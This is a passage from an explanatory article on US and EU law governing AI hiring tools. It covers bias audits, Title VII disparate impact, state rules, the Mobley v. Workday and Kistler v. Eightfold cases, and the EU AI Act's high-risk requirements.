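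In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Mills, the city's consumer protection department had misrouted complaints and reviewed posted audits only superficially. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement would not fix the gaps in what the audits measure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and its worked example seems to combine all of that data. Pymetrics could therefore have passed an audit based on its pooled figures. An audit also doesn't have to include evidence that the tool selects people who do the job well.

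### Disparate impact and job-relatedness

US employment law does connect group gaps with validity. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be discriminatory because of its disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it. Applicants first have to show that the practice has this effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have met the same need with a smaller gap.

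A rubric based on a job analysis helps with the employer's part. Suppose the office's ratio of 0.67 comes mostly from the record-keeping criterion. The office can produce the anchors, each applicant's score, and the job analysis, which shows that appeals officers rely on caseworkers' notes. A criterion for elegant prose would be much harder to defend. But if a model does the scoring, the office also needs evidence that the model's record-keeping scores measure record-keeping and not, for example, answer length.

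A classifier trained on game results needs a different defense. The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) accepted two main kinds of evidence: that a test samples the work itself, or that its scores correlate with job performance. The first was not enough for tests of general traits such as aptitude or personality. A game that measures risk-taking doesn't sample a caseworker's job the way a reply to an angry client does, so its vendor would normally need data on job performance. Showing that current employees play differently from other people doesn't establish that people with higher scores do better work.

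The last stage of the legal test matters for classifiers because equally accurate models can reject different people. A vendor may therefore be able to find a model with the same accuracy and a smaller racial gap. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such a model available, so their findings alone don't show that any employer broke the law.

### Who enforces the rules?

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. Applicants can still sue under Title VII. But an individual applicant rarely has the selection rates needed to prove a gap, while a federal agency can demand them.

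Some states have added their own rules. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the systems' data for four years, which makes it easier to investigate complaints. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

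### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case is against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

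In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she let claims proceed under California law even for applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. According to Sellers, she also kept a claim that the software penalizes applicants for signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

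The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two documents that Workday filed on November 10. The company argues that each employer decides which features to turn on and whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday and others handed over contain no ages. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

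Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. Most people who apply for a popular job are rejected or hear nothing, so their accounts would sound alike even if one group's chances were lower. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, but the ages are missing from the data. The applicants suing Workday may fail partly because they can't get the scores and ages they need.

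### Access to scores, and Europe's rules

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, concerns that lack of access. Mills reports that the plaintiffs accuse Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, of profiling and scoring applicants without adequate disclosure, and rely on consumer-reporting law, which lets people see and dispute reports such as credit records. If that law also covers hiring scores, applicants could correct a false entry without having to prove discrimination. They would still have trouble disputing a single overall score that came with no criteria.

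The European Union's AI Act regulates these tools in advance. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and places legal requirements on their suppliers and the employers that use them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. One requirement is oversight by people who can overrule the system. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to ignore every recommendation, so an employer could formally meet this requirement and still have reviewers who pass on nearly all of a model's bias.
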